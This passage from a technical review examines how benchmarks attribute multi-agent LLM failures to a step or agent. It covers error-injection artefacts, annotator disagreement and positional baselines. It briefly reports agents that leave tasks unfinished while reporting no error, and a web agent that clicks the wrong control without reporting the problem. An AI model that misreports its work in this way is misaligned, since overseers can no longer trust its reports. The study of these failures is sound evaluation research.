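Random guessing does well on Who&When Pro because many of its runs have only a few candidate steps. Reading a run step by step nearly doubles GPT-5.6 Luna's score there but helps little on Who&When. One likely reason is that everything before an injected error comes from a successful run, so the first mistake a judge finds is usually the labelled one. A natural failure may contain harmless mistakes before the decisive step, so a judge that stops at the first mistake will often choose too early a step.

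ReCast scored 91% after training on other failures from Who&When Pro, but for the Who&When tests it trained on a different dataset. The drop to 45% and 33% may therefore partly reflect the change in training data, as well as how much easier injected errors are to find.

### AgentForesight

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled failures to train a model that raises an alarm while a run is still going. Its dataset, AFTraj-2K, has about 2,300 successful and failed runs. Some of the failures are injected. For the natural ones, language models propose a decisive step, and other model calls check that the mistake is real, substantial, decisive and the earliest of its kind. To pass, a proposal must meet all four criteria in a majority of these checks.

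The trained model has 7 billion parameters. After each step, it either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and names a step and an agent. Training begins with pairs of prefixes that are identical except that the longer one includes the decisive step. The model should let the run continue after the shorter prefix and raise the alarm after the longer one. On AFTraj-2K and Who&When, the model outperformed GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with an F1 score for exact answers up to 19.9% higher than the best commercial model's.

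### Whether the earlier steps stay the same

The step where researchers inject an error is a good label only if nothing else important changed. Suppose they schedule an error for step 5 and run the whole system again. This time, the orchestrator might leave the year out of its request. The run would then contain an earlier mistake, but the label would still be step 5.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports that Liu and colleagues make this objection to AgenTracer and Aegis, but they do not say how often the earlier steps drift. The AgenTracer paper defines an injection as replacing one action and simulating only the steps after it, so the objection would apply to the software rather than the definition. Kong and colleagues set the agents' temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, which should reduce drift but may not eliminate it.

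Who&When Pro replays the recorded steps with stored tool results and aborts if the replay raises an exception. This is a stronger safeguard, but it would miss differences that raise no exception, such as a random-number sequence that restarts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured rate of agreement between Who&When Pro's restored and original runs.

### Whether the injected error caused the failure

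An injection pipeline relies on one successful run without the error and one failed run with it. The difference in outcome could be due to chance, since when Luan and colleagues reran successful runs without injecting an error, more than half of the reruns failed.

Suppose a system succeeds in 70% of continuations without an injected error, and that half of the injected errors are harmless and the other half always cause failure. Of 100 injections, the pipeline would keep the 50 that caused failure and also 15 harmless ones followed by an unrelated failure. About 23% of the labels would then be wrong.

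AgenTracer's search makes this worse because it tries several steps and keeps the first failure. Even if every injected error were harmless, trying five steps in such a system would produce a "decisive" error 83% of the time. Researchers could detect these cases with placebo replays from the same point, or require that a failure repeat. *VERSE* similarly counts a repair only if a second replay also solves the task.

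Even a fatal injected error may not be the first mistake in the run. In the museum example, the planner could forget to name the year and the searcher could still choose the right one. If researchers then corrupted the searcher's step, they would label step 2 as the error, although under the Who&When definition the planner's omission at step 1 comes first. For AFTraj-2K, Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by screening successful runs before injecting errors. The answer must strictly match the reference, no tool call may be invalid, and a language model, which can miss mistakes, must confirm that each step serves its stated purpose.

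Nor does injection settle what "decisive" means: the label marks where the error entered the run, not the last chance to avoid failure.

### Whether injected errors resemble natural ones

Kong and colleagues argue that their injected errors are realistic because MAST was derived from more than 150 natural failures. This supports their choice of error types, but it doesn't show that each type occurs at a realistic rate or that agents behave realistically when they make these errors. A planner may omit the year because its instructions never mention years, whereas an injected omission happens because another program required it. Injection also works only on tasks the system has already solved, so the data excludes failures on tasks beyond the system's ability.

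The same problem occurs in other fields. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which studies faults in cloud software, warns that faults written by models can be invalid, unrepresentative or equivalent to the original code.

*DataTrace* (2026) directly compares agents' diagnoses of real and injected faults, though the faults are in data pipelines rather than in the agents themselves. For the real faults, three models each diagnosed ten incidents twice.

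| Model | Correct on injected faults | Correct on real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |

The three models ranked in the same order on the injected faults and the real incidents, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The two sets had no family of faults in common. Almost all the real incidents came from wrongly specified logic that produced no visible symptom, while the injected set contained structural faults, some with explicit error messages. Injected faults might therefore show which model is better without showing how often it will be right. The two stronger models were more accurate on the real incidents, so injection does not necessarily make a test too easy.

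### Whether the editing leaves a trace

If an injected step looks different from its neighbours, a model can find it without identifying what went wrong. Xu and Gao tested this on Who&When Pro. In one run from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text-based household game, the agent declares in the faulty step that a book is ready to be placed, although it has not found the book. A judge should be able to recognise the mistake by comparing this step with an earlier one, which records that the book is not there.

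Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that cannot make such comparisons, because it scores each step from the words in that step alone. It then picks the step with the highest score. On tasks it had not seen, it found the labelled step in all 311 ALFAgent runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 59%. In smolagents, the only other text system in the benchmark that records the agents' reasoning, the classifier was right in 95% of 3,276 runs. Its largest weights in ALFAgent were on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now".

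The ALFAgent runs contain a second clue to where the error is. When the pipeline resumes a run after the error, the later steps have no written reasoning. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error in 310 of 311 runs, without using the content of that reasoning.

To test whether judges use this clue, Xu and Gao fine-tuned four models on the ALFAgent labels, two with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. All four scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error and left the error unchanged. The smaller models lost 98 and 99 percentage points, and the larger ones lost 36 and 31. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points. The word classifier, which cannot detect where the reasoning stops, also lost 9, so the extra text alone explains only a small part of the fine-tuned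 models' losses.

The classifier's success is harder to interpret, because it may be detecting traces left by the injection, or the faulty step may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader could identify it from that step alone. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests do not distinguish between these explanations. Paraphrasing the faulty step hardly affected GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, and the classifier still found 273 of 285 paraphrased errors, so particular phrases cannot fully explain its success.

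The missing reasoning is specific to ALFAgent, and a better pipeline could avoid it. When Zhao and colleagues checked their own data for detectable artefacts of this kind, one of their two injected datasets failed, and neither met all their conditions for use as evidence.

### Whether the training carries over

A tracer trained on injected errors is useful to a developer only if it also finds natural ones. AFTraj-2K contains both, and Xu and Gao separated the 108 injected failures in its official test set from the 55 natural ones. They counted a method as correct if its first alarm was at the labelled step.

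| Method | Injected | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading one step's words | 66% | 20% |
| Classifier using Qwen3-8B's activations | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% |

Both classifiers trained on AFTraj data and did far worse on the natural failures. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had no such training, did much better on those. The activation classifier had the highest overall score only because injected failures made up two thirds of the test.

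Part of the gap may come from the tasks, since every coding failure in the test set is injected, while most failures on general agent tasks are natural. Among the 68 failures on those general tasks, the classifiers' gaps shrank to 13 and 8 points, and either could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 468 such failures, a classifier given the words scored 64% on injected errors, against 45% for one given only features such as a step's position and length. On natural errors, the classifier given the words scored lower than the other, 58% against 63%.

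*AgenTracer* gives the best numerical evidence that training on injected failures can carry over to natural ones. Training raised Qwen3-8B's step accuracy on the natural failures in Who&When from 6% to 37% for CaptainAgent and from 3% to 21% for Magentic-One. But the training data also included natural failures labelled by replay, which may account for some or most of the gain. Kong and colleagues, who trained only on injected failures, also report better results on Who&When, but their labels contain no step numbers, so a model cannot learn from them to find the decisive step. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on injected failures and another on the same number of natural ones, then compare the two on natural failures whose labels have passed a placebo replay.

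## Disagreement among experts and among methods

Natural failures come without a known cause, so most benchmarks take their labels from people who read the traces. If experts often choose different steps, a method whose answer differs from the label may still have found a step that another expert would accept.

### How people made the labels

Zhang and colleagues labelled the 184 runs in Who&When in three rounds. First, they divided the runs among three experts. For each run, one expert named the agent and step responsible for the failure, gave a reason, and flagged the label if it seemed uncertain. Each expert flagged between 15% and 30% of their labels. The three experts then discussed the flagged labels until they all agreed. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any discrepancies.

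This procedure gives every run an agreed label, but it does not measure how often two experts would have chosen the same step independently. An expert who checks a colleague's label may accept a reasonable answer they would not have given themselves. Liang and colleagues had only one annotator per failed search, who started from candidate errors proposed by a language model.

In *DoVer*, Ma and colleagues later reviewed 29 Who&When runs in which Magentic-One attempted GAIA questions, and considered the label uncertain in 14. Nine contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. In five, two agents shared the fault. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. In one run, blaming either agent alone seems wrong, because the orchestrator told the web surfer to click a control that did not exist, and the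 web surfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.

GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the 15 runs with sound labels but only 7% of the other 14. GPT-4o named it in 44% and 24%, respectively. Doubtful labels probably explain part of the gap, but runs with several attempts would be harder to diagnose even with perfect labels.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues had a Claude model re-read 88 of the runs without the labels and find the earliest error that led to the failure. It chose the labelled step in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier choices need not contradict the labels, because often a plan already contained a wrong assumption and the labelled step acted on it. The later choices are more worrying, because when the researchers checked those 11 runs by hand, they found that in most of them the agents had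 repaired the labelled error, which was real, but left a different one uncorrected.

### Measured agreement

Other benchmarks had several people label the same run independently, which allows a direct measurement. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which they agree. But if annotators blame the web surfer in most runs, two of them will often agree by luck. Several statistics correct for this in the same basic way:

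corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Krippendorff's alpha, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa measure agreement among annotators. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The three differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement and how many annotators they allow.

| Benchmark | Agreement on the agent | Agreement on the step |
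|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant | alpha 0.72 | alpha 0.64 |
| SymFail | not applicable | all three annotators: 74% of runs |
| LongRCA Bench | 66% of pairs | 40% of pairs |

These figures all describe labels assigned before any discussion. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues then settled uncertain cases by expert consensus. For SymFail, the dataset from *Repair or Resample?*, a fourth annotator reviewed the three original labels and could overrule all three.

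Step-level agreement is easier to compare as the percentage of annotator pairs that chose the same step. In SymFail, at least two of the three annotators agreed in 96% of runs, which works out to 81% of pairs. In TraceElephant, an alpha of 0.64 would mean that about 66% of pairs agreed, assuming a 5% chance that two annotators pick the same step by luck. Agreement in LongRCA Bench is far lower than in either.

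*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures from tasks such as software repair, travel planning and web browsing. The runs average 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. Twenty-two computer science students labelled them, typically taking 30 to 40 minutes per run. Each label marks the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. Most runs had one annotator, but 294 had two or three, which gives 310 pairs of labels to compare.

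In 38% of those pairs, the annotators chose steps more than 20 apart. Only 31 of the 185 pairs that chose different steps (17%) chose steps within five of each other. The annotators had usually found different errors. When they blamed different agents, the median distance between their chosen steps was 42.

The low figure is most likely due to the length of the runs, since a longer run contains more errors to choose from and gives an annotator more to remember. The Claude model's answers for Who&When were also closer to the labels in shorter runs, falling within one step of the label in 66% of the short CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs.

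Instructions and practice may also affect how often annotators agree. SymFail's annotators first practised on examples with known answers, and they looked for the earliest point at which someone could have acted on the error. The LongRCA students agreed on the exact step in only 25% of pairs during a practice round. They agreed more often later, but on different runs.

The definition of a step also varies. In one LongRCA run, an agent planning a trip misread nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. It made this mistake for several hotels in a single output, which the benchmark splits into steps 73 to 77. The label is step 73, but the hotel that the team eventually chose appears at step 74. Two annotators who agree about the mistake could therefore choose different steps.

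### MP-Bench and the case for several answers

Kim and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement is legitimate, because people have different ideas of what the agents should have done. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs: 169 from Magentic-One, averaging 33 steps, and 120 from CaptainAgent, averaging 8. They hired three AI engineers through the freelancing site Upwork, after interviews and a trial annotation. All three judged every step of every run. For each step they marked as a failure, they explained why and described a better action. The work took about 346 hours.

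Of the steps that anyone marked, 56% were marked by only one annotator, 28% by two and 16% by all three. MP-Bench keeps these differences and ranks the steps in each run by how many annotators marked them.

To test models, the researchers asked each one three times to list all the mistakes in a run, then ranked the steps by how often it named them. They compared the two rankings using a measure called nDCG, which starts from this sum:

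DCG = Σ gain(i) / log₂(i + 1)

Here i is a step's place in the model's ranking, and the step's gain increases with the number of annotators who marked it. Dividing the sum by the best possible sum gives a score from 0 to 1. The table shows scores for the top five places.

| Model | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
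| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Every model did much better than chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that models looked weak in earlier studies because the benchmarks accepted only one answer, not because the models lacked ability.

The annotations do not quite support that conclusion, because the annotators had a different task from those in Who&When. They had to mark every incorrect action, including each repetition of the same mistake, rather than identify the one that caused the failure. In the ferry run, two people might both mark the wrong download and consider it decisive, but only one might also mark the careless check. The 56% therefore measures disagreement about the full list of mistakes, which could be much greater than disagreement about the cause.

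Some of those single marks may also be mistakes that the other two annotators overlooked. If all three agreed completely on what counts as a mistake, but each overlooked 30% of the mistakes at random, 19% of the marked steps would have only one mark. If each overlooked 60%, the share would be 55%, almost the figure in MP-Bench. Such carelessness is unlikely from people who passed a screening, but a lower rate could still explain part of the result. Showing each annotator the others' reasons and asking whether they accepted them would help separate oversights from differences of opinion.

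MP-Bench scores also can't be compared directly with step accuracy. A model can earn credit for several steps in the same run, including steps that only one person marked, so a score of 0.44 does not mean it was right 44% of the time. MP-Bench also tested newer models than the GPT-4o judge that did so badly in 2025. Current judges find the single labelled step in 45% to 50% of CaptainAgent runs, compared with estimates of 12% to 19% for random guessing, so a good model can score well above chance on a benchmark that accepts only one answer. A fairer test of the argument would score the same model's answers both ways.

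Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran six attribution methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 294 LongRCA Bench runs that had several annotators. They scored the methods against the final labels, then 10,000 more times against the original label of one randomly chosen annotator per run. The best method, RCTA, collects suspicious steps and checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. Its accuracy was 21.8% on the final labels and averaged 23.5% on the individual ones, and it ranked first in every draw. The annotators matched one another in 40% of pairs, so a method as good as an annotator should have scored about 40% on the individual labels. Human disagreement limits how high a method can score on this benchmark, but it doesn't explain why the best one stayed below 25%.

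The argument by In, Kim and colleagues about runs with more than one cause has stronger support. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 26 of 95 runs, not counting faults in the software running the agents. A single step number is an incomplete answer for those runs, however carefully the experts choose it.

Experts can still agree on one step if they follow a rule for choosing it. Two experts settled the disagreements in LongRCA Bench, and the final review removed only 60 of 1,200 runs, some for unresolved ambiguity and others for invalid or poorly supported labels. But that success depends partly on the rule, because when a failure has two independent causes, choosing the earliest unrepaired error selects one of them by convention.

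### Whether methods agree with one another

Automated methods also disagree, and the same method can give different answers when it is rerun on the same failure. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran RCTA three times on the same 30 failures, any two runs named the same step in only 50% to 57% of cases. In MP-Bench, answers from different models disagreed more than repeated answers from GPT-5.1 did.

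*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear example of judges failing in different ways on the same cases. The study covers coding agents whose commands pass through several layers of software before a program runs them. A layer can alter a correct command, for instance by removing quotation marks, and the agent then sees an error that appears to be its own. Two annotators agreed on the origin of 102 failed commands from real use. An intermediate layer had altered the command in 56 of them.

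The researchers gave these failures to the three Who&When procedures, using Qwen2.5-72B. The all-at-once judge blamed the language model in 97 cases and identified none of the 56 altered commands. The step-by-step judge identified 29 of them but wrongly blamed the software in 20 of the other 46 cases. Binary search did about the same, identifying 25 and wrongly blaming the software in 20. All three procedures agreed with the annotators at close to chance level, with kappas of 0.00 to 0.04. The all-at-once and step-by-step procedures must have given different answers in at least 49 of the 102 cases.

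A more capable judge might not have done much better, because the log shows the command the agent sent, not the one the program received. Yang and colleagues checked what each layer had received and reached a kappa of 0.77.

Replay can miss the same kind of fault. On a separate set of 137 failures that the software had caused, one replay method sent the original commands through a temporary file. The file bypassed one layer but not another, so the method detected all 20 failures that arose in the first layer and none of the 48 that arose in the second.

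No published study appears to have run a judge, a spectrum method and a replay method on the same failures and compared their answers case by case. Comparisons of total accuracy don't show whether the methods find the same failures. On Who&When, for example, FAMAS found 29% of the labelled steps and the best GPT-4o procedure found 20%. Together they could have found anywhere from 29%, if FAMAS was right on every run that GPT-4o got right, to 49%, if they were never right on the same run. The closer the combined figure is to 49%, the more reason there is to pay for running both.

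Combining several judges raised the top score on MP-Bench from 0.44 to 0.50 on the Magentic-One runs and from 0.79 to 0.82 on the CaptainAgent runs. The best combinations joined two OpenAI models with one from Anthropic. But these scores measure agreement with people who had read the same logs, and in *ReplayRCA* a model's agreement with the consensus label had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with its success at repair. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that pooling automated readers does not by itself make an attribution reliable. It recommends leaving a case unresolved if the trace does not identify one origin, and recording which observation is missing. For an altered command, the missing observation would be the text the program received, which more judges could not supply.

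### When the fault lies outside the agents

Some failures are not any agent's fault, but the Who&When guideline required annotators to blame one anyway. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Annotators blamed the orchestrator in 4 of the 25 and another agent, usually the web surfer, in the other 21. Those labels may still be right, since an agent may have made a fatal mistake before the crash, but nobody knows how the runs would have ended without the filter.

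The task can also be defective. Ma and colleagues left a thirtieth GAIA question out of their review because it mentioned a year that could be read in two ways. An agent that chose the unintended reading could do everything right and still fail. LongRCA Bench allows a failure to be attributed to the task only when the instructions and the official test explicitly contradict each other, so a merely vague instruction does not qualify.

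*Verifying the Verifiers* studies this problem in coding benchmarks, where a failure may come from an ambiguous specification, a test that passes or fails at random, or a broken environment. Human annotators separated such defects from agent failures with a kappa of 0.929, far higher than the agreement in other benchmarks on which step caused the failure. However, the annotators were answering a broader question, which doesn't require locating the agent's mistake.

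The study also tested three models as automated judges, with three levels of access: the text alone, permission to read the files, or a sandbox where the judge could run the code and tests. GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox did best, reaching a kappa of 0.833. Being able to run code helped some models more than others. Weaker judges tended to attribute too many failures to the task, producing plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the cause.

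The opposite happened with the altered commands, where the all-at-once judge nearly always blamed the language model. A team therefore cannot correct the verdicts by assuming that judges are always biased in the same direction. If the team uses the verdicts to choose which failures to train on, blaming a sound task discards a useful example, and blaming the agent for a broken test is as harmful as blaming it for a broken tool.

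## Benchmark scores that a rule blind to content can match

A benchmark is a poor test if most of its labelled steps fall at the same place in the run, even if every expert accepts the labels. A rule that chooses a step only by its place in the run is a positional baseline. If nine in ten labelled steps are final steps, a baseline that always chooses the last step scores 90%, so a judge that scores 80% has not shown that it can find failures.

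Naagarajan and Streif measured how well rules that ignore content do on several benchmarks, including their own, SILENT-Bench. SILENT-Bench uses the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent looks up and changes records for a simulated customer. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state. In what they call silent failures, the agent leaves the task unfinished but reports no error, and often signs off politely.

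### Why the last step scores so well

The table shows step accuracy on the five parts of SILENT-Bench. The methods in the last column include a GPT-4o judge and a program that picks the step with the most unusual activations.

| Agent and domain | Failed runs | Average steps | Random guess | Always the last step | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, retail | 110 | 4.8 | 31% | 96% | 12% |
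| Llama-3.1-8B, airline | 34 | 5.5 | 50% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, airline | 39 | 8.6 | 14% | 67% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-27B, airline | 27 | 9.6 | 11% | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, airline | 47 | 9.4 | 11% | 15% | 32% |

The paper's headline figure, that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time, covers the first three rows. Most failures in these rows are omissions rather than harmful actions that made the goal unreachable. By convention, an omission is labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which is the hand-off to a human or the last use of a tool, usually at or near the end of the run. Short runs also raise the rule's score. In 14 of the 34 airline failures by Llama-3.1-8B, the run has only one step, so the last step is the only possible answer.

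Naagarajan and Streif attribute the low score in the last row to harmful actions, but these account for only 15 of the 47 Qwen failures and cannot fully explain it. The other 32 failures are omissions, and the last-step rule is right only 7 times, so at least 25 omissions must be labeled at an earlier step. Perhaps the agent kept talking to the customer after its last tool call. How well the rule scores therefore depends on how an agent behaves after giving up, as well as on the convention.

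Judges score below the last-step rule partly because they tend to select an early step as the cause. In the 32 Llama-3.1-70B runs with at least six steps, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps 18 times and the labelled step 6 times. Telling Mistral-24B about the convention fixed most of its errors on the Llama-3.1-8B airline runs. On the 70B runs, it raised the model's accuracy only from 5% to 31%, less than half the last-step rule's score.

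### How many failures have a decisive step

In a larger set of runs by Llama-3.1-8B, Naagarajan and Streif used replay to look for decisive steps that do not depend on the convention. After each step of a failed run, they checked whether the correct operations could still produce the required database. They counted a step as verified if this was possible before the step but not after it.

Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a step after which even a perfect agent could not have finished the task. The share was 36% for airline tasks (56 of 154) and 2% for retail tasks (10 of 442). In the other 530 failures, a perfect agent could have taken over at the end and still finished the task.

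On 38 failures with verified steps, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time (95% interval 29% to 61%), compared with 42.5% for random guessing. The verified steps came 42% of the way through the run on average. The rule's advantage had disappeared, which supports the view that the advantage came from the labels. But random guessing does well here because the runs are short, and 38 runs are too few to rule out a moderate advantage.

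The test for a verified step is also narrow, because a step qualifies only if even a perfect agent could no longer succeed after it. An agent that misreads a booking at step 2 and gives up at step 5 has no verified step, even if correcting the misreading would have made the run succeed. The 11% is therefore the share of failures with an irreversible mistake, and the share with an identifiable cause could be much higher.

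The share varies widely between settings:

| Failed runs | Share with a verified decisive step |
|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Llama-3.1-8B | 2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent | 8% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama-3.1-8B | 36% |
| τ²-bench retail, GPT-4.1 | 63% |
| τ²-bench telecom, GPT-4.1 | 87% |

Changing only the agent can also matter. On the airline tasks, none of Mistral-24B's 30 failures had a verified step. The coding figure depends heavily on the criterion for counting a run as lost. It is 8% if the criterion is that the known fix no longer makes the software's tests pass, but 52% if it is that the fix can no longer be applied to the changed files. The paper also reports that the first criterion located a decisive step in 120 of the 198 coding failures, which is hard to reconcile with 8%.

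Results differ under a looser definition. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied three models on simulated household tasks, where a program can calculate the shortest route to the goal from any state. In 59% of failed runs, some action lengthened that route or made the goal unreachable. The first such action came early, at a median of turn 8 to 12 out of 30. For one model, correcting it raised the success rate on replay from 8% to 59%. But leaving the mistake in place and supplying the right action at the next two turns raised the rate to 58%, so most of these mistakes had not determined the outcome.

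Some failures can't be traced to a single step. Shen and colleagues had a coding agent attempt 150 tasks eight times each, and it failed every attempt on 28 of them. They call a task "doomed" when the agent's chance of success is already close to zero before the first step. They divide the other failures into cliffs, where one step accounts for at least half of the lost chance of success, and erosion, where the loss is more spread out. A benchmark that requires one step number as the answer doesn't distinguish between these three kinds of failure.

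### Measuring the gain over position

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's lift:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

The calculation needs only the labels, the length of each run and the method's answers:

1. Score three rules on the failed runs: always the first step, always the middle step and always the last. Calculate the accuracy of random guessing too, which is the average of 1/n for runs of n steps.
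2. Choose the best of the three rules on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half. Repeat this with many random splits and average the results. Choosing and scoring a rule on the same runs would make it look slightly too good.
3. Subtract the rule's accuracy from the method's.
4. Calculate an interval for the lift by resampling the runs, and compare the method with the rule run by run to test whether the gain could be chance.
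5. When testing several methods or benchmarks, correct for the number of comparisons.

Here is an invented benchmark with eight failed runs:

| Run | Steps | Labelled step | Method's answer | Method right? | Last step right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | yes | yes |
| B | 7 | 7 | 3 | no | yes |
| C | 5 | 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| E | 7 | 7 | 7 | yes | yes |
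| F | 5 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| G | 7 | 4 | 4 | yes | no |
| H | 3 | 3 | 2 | no | yes |

The method is right in six of the eight runs, or 75%, while random guessing would average 21%. Choosing the rule that does best on runs A to D gives the last-step rule, which scores 50% on runs E to H. Choosing on E to H gives the same rule, which scores 75% on A to D. These two scores average 62.5%, so the method beats the rule by 12.5 points, compared with 54 points over random guessing.

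Even that improvement is a difference of only one run. The method succeeds where the rule fails in runs C, F and G, and the reverse happens in B and H. If each were equally likely to win any of these five runs, the method would win at least three of them half the time, so these results do not show that it is better than the rule.

### Which methods keep an advantage

Naagarajan and Streif made 30 such comparisons on 14 sets of failures from five benchmarks. In eight, the lift was positive and its interval excluded zero, and six of these remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All six came from ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a written maths solution. A Qwen2.5-7B judge kept its advantage on all four parts of ProcessBench, with lifts of 11 to 33 points. Mistral-24B kept its advantage on the two easier parts, with lifts of 29 and 14 points,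 but not on the two sets of olympiad-level problems.

In the study, no method run on agent traces reliably beat a rule that ignores their content. The GPT-4o judge scored 17 points above such a rule on the Qwen airline runs and 14 points above it on the CaptainAgent runs in Who&When, but neither difference was statistically reliable. The original Who&When code, run with Qwen2.5-7B, named the labelled step in 15.1% of CaptainAgent runs, slightly below the 15.9% achieved by always naming the first step. These models are older or fairly small, so the results are weak evidence about the best current judges.

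A separate test applied the correction to ten published Who&When results. The best positional rule was to pick the first step for the CaptainAgent runs and the last step for the Magentic-One runs, where it scored 12.1%.

| Method | Runs | Step accuracy | Lift in points (95% interval) | Reliable gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | CaptainAgent | 52% | +36 (25 to 46) | yes |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | CaptainAgent | 43% | +27 (16 to 37) | yes |
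| CORRECT | CaptainAgent | 38% | +22 (12 to 33) | yes |
| AgenTracer, not given the answer | CaptainAgent | 37% | +21 (11 to 32) | yes |
| Best original Who&When procedure | CaptainAgent | 25% | +10 (−1 to 19) | no |
| CHIEF | Magentic-One | 29% | +17 (2 to 31) | yes |
| RAFFLES | Magentic-One | 28% | +16 (2 to 29) | yes |
| AgenTracer | Magentic-One | 21% | +9 (−5 to 21) | no |
| CORRECT | Magentic-One | 17% | +5 (−7 to 17) | no |
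| Best original Who&When procedure | Magentic-One | 9% | −3 (−14 to 7) | no |

Only total scores were available for these methods, so it was not possible to compare the answers run by run, which would have been a more sensitive test.

A judge's lift also depends on which rules it is compared with. Always naming the second step scores 26% on the CaptainAgent runs, well above any of the three standard rules. The best original procedure scores just below that, and the GPT-4o judge's lift shrinks from 14 points to 4. The four CaptainAgent results with reliable gains in the table are still at least 11 points above the second-step rule, though the researchers did not repeat their significance tests with it. Current judges score 45% to 50%, about 20 points above the rule.

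### How far the problem extends

*ReplayRCA* cites the 67% to 96% range as a result on "existing suites", but Naagarajan and Streif found it only in three parts of their own customer-service benchmark. In Who&When, the labelled step comes on average 37% of the way through the CaptainAgent runs and 46% of the way through the Magentic-One runs, so no simple rule comes close to those scores. The scores in that range also measure agreement with labels. When *ReplayRCA* scored repairs instead, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered the model's score by 17 points.

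A benchmark on which positional rules do poorly can also be hard for a model judge. TRAIL contains 143 long agent traces in which people marked every error they found. The best positional rules score 10% on one part and 3% on the other, and a GPT-4o judge never named the exact labelled step. Most of these traces contain several marked errors, so the single step used for scoring is only one of the possible answers.

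Position can be a strong clue outside customer service too. Xu and Gao tested rules that choose the last or second-to-last step on Who&When Pro, a benchmark in which researchers injected the errors. The rules were right in 51% of its 6,257 text runs, but their accuracy ranged from 0% for the agent system DyLAN to 79% for MathChat, which solves maths problems. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 33% on a sample of the text runs when it read each log in one prompt, which looks less impressive next to the rules' 51% than next to random guessing.

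On the video runs in Who&When Pro, always choosing the last step correctly located the error 63% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4.1, averaged over two systems. For one of the systems, GPT-4.1 chose the last step in 744 of 748 runs and found only 2 of the 348 errors that came earlier.

For the other system, GPT-4.1 scored 7 points below the rule but clearly did more than guess by position. It found 27 of the 45 errors that came before the last step, and scored lower than the rule because it missed 39 of the 123 errors at the last step. Negative lift therefore does not prove that a method ignores the content of a run. Xu and Gao recommend reporting both the cases that only the method gets right and the cases that only the rule gets right, because both counts can be large even when the difference between them is small.

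### What to report with a score

A positional baseline has to guess a position where the benchmark's errors tend to occur. *ReCast* compares its method with random guessing and with always choosing the first step, but on Who&When Pro the end of the run is a much better guess than the first step. *ReCast* scores 91% there, far above what guessing either position would score, so its result does not depend on which one the baseline uses. A weaker method, however, could look successful only because the baseline was poor.

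Evaluations should report run length because it determines the accuracy of random guessing and can help predict whether a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif measured how often failure detectors gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. Step count alone scored 0.72, while their activation-based detector scored 0.79. Length was a useful clue for airline tasks, where failed runs were longer, but not for retail tasks, where they were slightly shorter.

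A fuller report of GPT-5.5's result on the CaptainAgent runs would give its 45% step accuracy with the interval of 37% to 54%, the average run length of nearly nine steps, and the 26% accuracy achieved by always naming the second step. It would also give the lift over that rule, about 19 points, with an interval calculated from the individual answers. Finally, it would state what share of the failures have a decisive step that replay can verify, and what test was used. That share is unknown for Who&When because its published logs are too incomplete for replay.

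## Failures that belong to the interaction and to no component

Step accuracy rewards a method for naming one step, even if every agent in the failed run did its job. In another version of the ferry task, the web agent has instructions to pass on files unchanged, and it downloads the right file. The ferry operator uses a dot to separate thousands, so 1.200 means 1,200 passengers. The coding agent has instructions to treat a dot as a decimal point, so its script reads the figure as 1.2. Fourteen days had more than 500 passengers, but the script misses the three that had more than 1,000. The system answers 11, although both agents followed their instructions.

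### When every part follows its rules

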